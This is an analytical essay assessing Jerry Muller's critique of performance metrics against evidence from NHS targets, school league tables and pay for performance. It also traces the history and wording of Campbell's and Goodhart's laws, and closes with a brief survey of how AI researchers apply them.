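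Muller differs more from Holmstrom and Milgrom over intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a job for its own sake. In their model a bonus redirects a worker's effort but does not make the worker care less. Muller argues that a bonus can make people care less, especially teachers and medical staff. In 1999 the psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found that people who expected a reward for an interesting task tended to spend less free time on it afterwards, while praise often had the opposite effect. But most of the experiments were short and involved children or students. They also measured what people did once the reward had gone, not how well a nurse works while a bonus is still on offer.

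Economists have raised the same concern. Gibbons (1998), in *Incentives in Organizations*, urged agency theorists to learn from sociology and social psychology. Frey, Homberg and Osterloh (2013) question whether a theory that neglects intrinsic motivation suits public service at all. Honig (2022), in *Managing for Motivation as Public Performance Improvement Strategy in Education*, argues that managers who support their employees' judgment will often improve a public agency more than conventional reforms would. If these writers are right, a target can do harm even when nobody cheats. But people can resent a target and still do better work because of it, so its effect on their morale does not show whether the public benefits.

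### New Public Management

Muller believes this way of thinking passed from economics into government through New Public Management. The political scientist Christopher Hood popularized the name in a 1991 article, "A Public Management for All Seasons?". He listed seven doctrines, including explicit measures of performance, control by results instead of procedures, more competition, and management methods from private business. He traced these doctrines to a group of economic theories that included principal-agent theory, and to a tradition of business-style management that went back to Taylor's scientific management.

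This supports Muller's account of where the movement came from, although Hood was comparing doctrines and did not document what ministers had read. Hood also saw that the two sources could conflict, because the economists wanted contracts and competition to keep officials in check, while the management writers wanted to give managers more freedom. He added that the doctrines were mainly about efficiency, and that reformers had yet to show they could pursue it without weakening honesty or resilience.

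Muller's main British example is a 1987 plan by Margaret Thatcher's government to use a range of performance indicators to decide how much money each university received. The Jarratt committee on university efficiency had already recommended such indicators in 1985, and the body that distributed university grants began rating research in 1986.

Elie Kedourie, a historian and political theorist at the London School of Economics, attacked the government's policy in two pamphlets. He argued that efficiency depends on purpose. A business is more efficient than a similar one if it earns a higher return on what it uses, but "a university is not a business", so demanding efficiency from it means little until someone has said what it is for. Kedourie also criticized the universities' recent past, which he described as two decades of government-sponsored excess. He was astonished that a Conservative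 government could act so much against its own ideals, and could explain this only by "an irresistible spirit of the times".

Hood's account helps explain the policy. Ministers who distrusted state planners for spending other people's money could distrust professors for the same reason. The government could then see indicators as a way to discipline the public sector, even though, as Kedourie saw, imposing them required more central control.

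In *A Government That Worked Better and Cost Less?* (2015), Hood and Ruth Dixon examined three decades of figures for British central government. They found that running costs had risen in real terms and that complaints and legal challenges had also increased. These findings are hard to reconcile with what the reformers had promised. But the study includes no comparable government that avoided the reforms, so it cannot show whether costs and complaints would have risen even more without them.

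### Targets in hospitals and surgeries

On Rorotoko, Muller names the National Health Service among the British institutions at the leading edge of metric fixation. From 2001 the government gave English hospital trusts between zero and three stars each year, based mainly on whether they had met a few key targets. Managers of the worst trusts could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Hood examined the system in "What's Measured Is What Matters" (2006). The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent by 2004.

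Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming from audits and official inquiries. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had altered recorded times to meet the target. At Bristol Eye Hospital, staff met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. An estimated 25 patients lost their sight as a result. These cases are strong evidence that gaming happened and could do serious harm. They don't show how much of the improvement was false, because nobody had audited the figures systematically and there was no comparison with a health service without the targets.

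In 2008, Carol Propper and colleagues compared how the proportions of people waiting more than six, nine and twelve months for planned treatment changed in England and Scotland. Scotland had a similar health service, free to patients, but did not adopt the English system of targets, published results and sanctions. England's long waits fell relative to Scotland's in both published and unpublished figures, though the size of the difference depended on which figures were used.

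In a second paper in 2010, they found no sign that English hospitals had shortened waits by neglecting less closely monitored care or by sending patients home in worse health. The comparison is good evidence that the improvement was not all gaming. But it measures the combined effect of the target, the publicity and the threat to managers' jobs, so it cannot show how much each contributed. National averages could also miss harm on the scale of the Bristol case.

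Muller uses the four-hour target as an example, reporting that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. In 2018 Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated the target's effect on patients, using the unusually large number who left emergency departments just before the limit. They found that it shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14 per cent, although doctors also admitted more people to hospital. Their estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened to these patients without the target. Still, the target measured waiting times, not survival, so the result seriously challenges Muller's use of the example.

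Muller has better evidence from surgery and from pay for performance. His 2015 essay quotes a review of public reporting in heart care, which found little sign that reporting improved treatment and clear evidence that some surgeons avoided high-risk patients. In the book he quotes another review, which found that better-designed studies of paying doctors for performance were less likely to show significant improvements.

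A more recent study suggests that such payments can have some effect. In 2016 Scotland abolished a scheme that paid family doctors for meeting quality indicators, while England kept it. Daniel Morales and colleagues compared the two countries in the *BMJ* in 2023. One year after the change, Scotland's performance had fallen relative to England's on 12 of 16 indicators, and after three years it was still lower on 10. The comparison tests the effect of payment more directly than the waiting-time studies do. But the data came from doctors' records, and doctors no longer paid for recording a check may have done it without writing it down.

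### School league tables

Wales provides a test of publishing results. England and Wales had both published tables of secondary schools' examination results since 1992, and newspapers turned them into rankings. In July 2001 the Welsh government stopped publishing the tables but kept the examinations. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English ones and compared results in 2000 and 2001 with those from 2004 to 2008. They allowed for pupils' earlier attainment, school spending and other differences.

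After the tables ended, Welsh pupils scored an average of 1.92 grades lower in total across their GCSEs, the examinations taken at 16, than the comparison predicted. The share with at least five good passes was 3.4 percentage points lower. Burgess and colleagues say this is about as harmful as adding eight pupils to a class of thirty. The damage was greatest in schools whose pupils started with the lowest attainment, where the share with five good passes was 7.3 points lower. There was no clear effect in the quarter of schools with the highest attainment.

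The newspaper rankings did not use the average number of grades as their headline figure, so a fall in both measures suggests that English schools had not simply been gaming the headline figure. This evidence is less conclusive because both measures also counted vocational qualifications as equivalents of GCSEs, and England introduced new equivalents in 2005, two years before Wales. Burgess and colleagues reply that these made up only 4.3 per cent of a middling English pupil's points in 2006, but the effect they estimate is about as small, at between 4 and 5 per cent of an average pupil's points. Their better argument is that weaker pupils took these qualifications more often, so the new ones should have produced different trends in schools with weaker and stronger pupils. They found no significant difference between those trends.

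The study is strong evidence that publishing results can raise examination scores. It has no data on curiosity, history lessons that nobody examined, or teachers' morale, so it is no answer to Arnold's objection that a school may get its pupils through examinations and still educate them badly. It also tests only the effect of publication, since the Welsh examinations still mattered as much to pupils and local officials still monitored the results.

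The American evidence is also more favourable than Muller suggests. In his 2015 essay he writes that the benefits of No Child Left Behind were "elusive" and that primary-school scores had risen no faster than before the law. He cites a paper by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, but only for what the law's supporters hoped to achieve. Dee and Jacob compared states that were new to this kind of accountability with states that already had it. Burgess and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that Dee and Jacob found no effect on reading but an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations in mathematics at about age ten. A simple comparison of scores before and after the law could not reveal this modest gain. The gain doesn't refute Muller's evidence of teachers changing pupils' answers or schools neglecting untested subjects.

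*A new economics of public services*, a paper on reforms in Britain and New Zealand, offers one explanation for these results. It argues that well-designed targets worked, while attempts to make public services compete like businesses ran into problems, and that damage to reputation motivates people more than money does. The Welsh findings fit this fairly well. The effect of ending the tables did not depend on how many other schools were nearby, so competition for pupils is unlikely to be the main cause. Muller counts public rankings as rewards, so he cannot exclude such cases from metric fixation merely because no bonus was involved. These studies show that some targets with serious penalties brought real benefits, but they do not establish how often targets succeed, because researchers could study only the schemes that happened to have a good comparison.

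## How the book uses Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Muller introduces both laws in his first chapter, before he mentions Lowe. In the chapters that Barnes & Noble reprints, he says that two social scientists on opposite sides of the Atlantic formulated the "typical pattern of dysfunction" in 1975, apparently independently. He quotes Campbell's law accurately, gives Goodhart's law as "Any measure used for control is unreliable", and then offers his own combined version, "anything that can be measured and rewarded will be gamed."

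Muller therefore uses the laws to show readers what to look for in a Victorian school or a modern police force, not as a stage in the history that runs from Lowe to New Public Management. Laws from the 1970s can explain events of the 1860s if they describe how people generally respond to measurement. But their wording then matters, because a law that states a tendency supports a weaker diagnosis than one that allows no exceptions.

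### Four forms of gaming

In his second chapter Muller lists recurring flaws in the use of metrics. Some of them involve no dishonesty, such as measuring what an organisation spends because its results are harder to measure. He then describes the two laws as warnings about attempts to game a metric "when much is at stake", and names four forms of gaming. The book has examples of each:

- Choosing easy cases, or "creaming". Ed Burns, a Baltimore detective, wanted to build cases against major drug dealers. His superiors preferred to arrest teenagers on street corners, because every arrest counted the same.
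- Lowering standards. Airlines improve their punctuality figures by lengthening the scheduled flying time.
- Omitting or distorting data. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation* quotes Muller's account of a whistle-blower who told a parliamentary committee in 2014 that London police had recorded robberies as "theft snatch".
- Cheating. American teachers and principals altered pupils' test answers after No Child Left Behind raised the stakes.

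The list works well as a diagnostic tool. Under the Revised Code, teachers entered able children at too low a level and passed the arithmetic questions to friends, which are clear cases of lowering standards and cheating. But the four forms do very different amounts of harm. Altering answers makes a test useless, while when airlines lengthen their scheduled flight times, flights get no faster but passengers know more accurately when they will land.

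### Campbell's case for experiments

Campbell's law appears in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), which is mostly an argument for more measurement. Campbell wanted governments to treat new policies as experiments, preferably by offering a programme to randomly chosen people and comparing them with others who went without it. His favourite example was a New Jersey trial that topped up the incomes of about 600 poor working families for three years and followed another 600 who received nothing. Its main finding was that a guaranteed income did not make the employed poor work less.

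Campbell had limited faith in officials' discretion. He complained that administrators felt they were "playing God" when they chose people by lottery, but not when they relied on their "own incompetent and partisan judgement". He also thought evaluators should collect the opinions of staff, clients and their families. If those opinions contradicted the figures, he thought they should distrust the figures until they understood why. Muller would agree with that advice, but he trusts experienced judgment more than Campbell did.

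Near the end of the paper, Campbell presents the law as a pair of "pessimistic laws". The first is that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure it comes under, which makes it less trustworthy. The second is that greater use also makes the indicator more likely to damage the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell limits both claims with the words "at least for the U.S. scene" and describes his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", qualifications that Muller omits.

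Campbell's first example compares votes with census figures in Chicago. Officials guarded the vote with elaborate precautions and the census with very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

He then turns to police departments, whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. The false confessions made the figures a less reliable measure of police work, and the justice system also suffered because burglars got lighter sentences.

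The school example resembles Lowe's scheme. In Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, private contractors taught struggling pupils and earned money according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test. Campbell still thought such tests could be good indicators of achievement "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but he objected to making the score the goal of teaching.

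Campbell also discusses the body count in Vietnam, and his account of its origin complicates Muller's. He says the military adopted it as a more cautious measure because earlier estimates of enemy casualties had been unverifiable and unbelievably large. Commanders then began to judge battalions by it. Campbell also blames the pursuit of bodies to count for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the My Lai massacre, but he offers no evidence about Calley's motives.

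Campbell wanted to keep indicators but protect them better from corruption. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator had exposed the teaching of test answers, and in a similar experiment in Seattle, the teachers' union acted as a watchdog. He recommended making such checks permanent. He also suggested studying why the census and the cost-of-living index seemed fairly resistant to corruption. Finally, he urged researchers to evaluate programmes and never individuals, partly because staff who feared for their careers would sabotage the research. This last proposal is the most relevant to Muller's subject because it would keep the measurement but remove much of the personal reward and punishment.

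### Goodhart and the money supply

Goodhart's law comes from *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on British policy that Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave in Sydney in July 1975 and reprinted in 1984. In the 1960s, economists had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, which suggested that the Bank could control the money supply by changing interest rates. In 1971 the authorities removed their ceilings on bank lending, and banks began to compete harder for deposits. The money supply then grew by about a quarter in each of 1972 and 1973, much faster than the old equations predicted.

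Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". An example from the American economist Sumner, in *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, helps to explain why. Suppose that M2, a measure of money that includes cash and most bank deposits, has closely followed total spending in the economy. The central bank decides to control spending by controlling M2. With some invented figures:

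| | M2 | Annual spending | Spending per dollar of M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | $100 billion | $200 billion | 2.0 |
| After the target | $100 billion | $220 billion | 2.2 |

The bank has hit its target but failed to hold spending at $200 billion, because its restrictions led savers to put extra money into funds that pay more interest, fall outside M2 and are almost as easy to spend from. Nobody has cheated, since the savers wanted a better return and may never have heard of the target. The figure for M2 is correct, but it is no longer a good guide to spending. A teaching text from Lancaster University makes the same point with a government that tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings, even though couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

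Goodhart later described the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls noticing by 1975 that the relationships had broken down most severely for the very measures of money that countries had chosen as targets. He is probably including some later events, since West Germany announced its first money target in late 1974, the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975, and Britain did not publish one until 1976. In Britain, the banking reforms of 1971 might also have upset the old equations even if nobody had used them for control. The episode behind the law is therefore not a clean test of it, though the law may well be right.

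### How the wording changed

Muller states Goodhart's law as "Any measure used for control is unreliable". This is about a single measure, but Goodhart was writing about a regularity, meaning a relationship between two quantities. In the money example the measure stays accurate while the relationship fails, so "unreliable" is the wrong word. Muller also drops Goodhart's "tend to", which turns a tendency into a rule. It is unclear where he found his wording, which is neither Goodhart's original nor the version most people now quote.

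The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces this wording to a 1997 article on auditing in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was discussing examination results. Once universities expect most students to get an upper second-class degree, the grade is less informative about any particular student, even if every student has earned it. Strathern took the name of the law from Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar who had applied it to accountability in 1996. Her subject was much closer to Muller's than Goodhart's was, and her sentence would have suited his book better than the one he used.

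None of these statements means that anything measured and rewarded "will be gamed", as Muller puts it. Campbell's claim is one of degree, and he looked for safeguards because pressure to corrupt an indicator does not always succeed. Muller's sentence is also ambiguous. It is nearly always true that somebody will game a measure, but knowing this does little to help a manager decide whether to keep using it. The stronger reading, that gaming will ruin the measure, is often false. English hospitals gamed their waiting-time targets, for example, but comparisons with Scotland indicate that some of the improvement was real.

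Goodhart's later comments give Muller some support. In *Goodhart's law* he says that people usually have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet a target. He adds that the authorities also want to claim success, and may ignore manipulation when they see it. Goodhart came to accept gaming as one way his law operates, although his 1975 remark was not about gaming.

### Who came first

Muller's date of 1975 is roughly right for both men, but Campbell was probably earlier. Campbell presented a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Dartmouth College first published it in a 1975 volume, then allowed the reprint of December 1976. Goodhart spoke in July 1975, and a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography dates the printed volume to 1976. Many writers cite the 1979 journal version of Campbell's *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, which makes him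 look later than Goodhart.

Jeffrey Rodamar concluded in "There Ought to Be a Law! Campbell versus Goodhart" (2018) that Campbell came first. Manheim accepts this in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), but distinguishes Campbell's interest in how people exploit metrics from Goodhart's observation that conclusions drawn from past data fail when the rules change. On this reading, Muller is probably right that the two men worked independently, but wrong to treat Goodhart's law as a variation on Campbell's.

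Students of organisations already knew this problem well by 1975, and Campbell contributed a memorable general statement of it. He cites V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements", which collected examples from American offices and Soviet factories of people pursuing a measure at the expense of their organisation. Ridgway doubted that the usual remedy of adding more measures would work. Campbell was more hopeful about using several imperfect indicators, but acknowledged Ridgway's doubts. He also drew on Peter Blau's study of an employment office, where staff who were judged by the number of interviews they conducted rushed them.

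### Measures that fail without gaming

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can stop tracking the goal it stands in for. Only one of them requires someone with conflicting aims.

They call the simplest kind regressional. If a school's score is its true quality plus luck, the schools with the highest scores tend to be lucky as well as good. Suppose quality and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. Schools that score 20 points above average will then average only 10 points above the mean in quality. This happens without any manipulation, and it affects any measure that contains some error.

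In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds under ordinary conditions fails outside them. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built to measure, so its readings no longer predict the damage. In the causal kind, the person using the measure changes the system. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind, so that the measurements used to choose the site are no longer valid. Goodhart's experience with money is closest to the causal kind, although savers and banks were reacting too. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories do not exactly match the original laws.

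They place gaming and Campbell's law in the adversarial kind. An agent with different goals acts on the measure, as the Texarkana contractors did when they taught the test answers. Such an agent can also exploit the other weaknesses. Campbell mentions rumours that some education programmes admitted only the children with the lowest scores on a first test. Some of those children had just had a bad day, so the group's average would rise on the second test even if the children had learned nothing.

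The distinction matters for Muller's diagnosis because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. An auditor can catch a teacher who changes answers, but cannot remove the luck from a test score. To make gaming harder, Manheim suggests keeping some measures secret or choosing them at random, though he admits that secrecy can damage trust. Secrecy would also conflict with the belief that publishing results secures accountability. Muller's second chapter already covers several failures that involve no gaming, so his list of flaws is more complete than the sentence he uses to sum up the laws.

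Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the laws because many AI systems learn by maximising a numerical score. Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky argued in *The Problem with Metrics Is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) that overemphasis on metrics leads to gaming and short-term thinking, and recommended using several metrics alongside qualitative accounts. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which Goodhart himself co-wrote, analyses predictions that go wrong because people manipulate the data about themselves. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, cite Muller's point that indicators can displace an organisation's purpose. They apply it to scientific conferences, where reviewers with too little time to check results rely on signs such as benchmark scores, which gives authors more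 reason to improve those signs than to be right. They think AI could make this worse by imitating human reviews, or better by checking the claims in papers. They derive this from a deliberately simple model, which they say does not describe in detail how a conference committee behaves.
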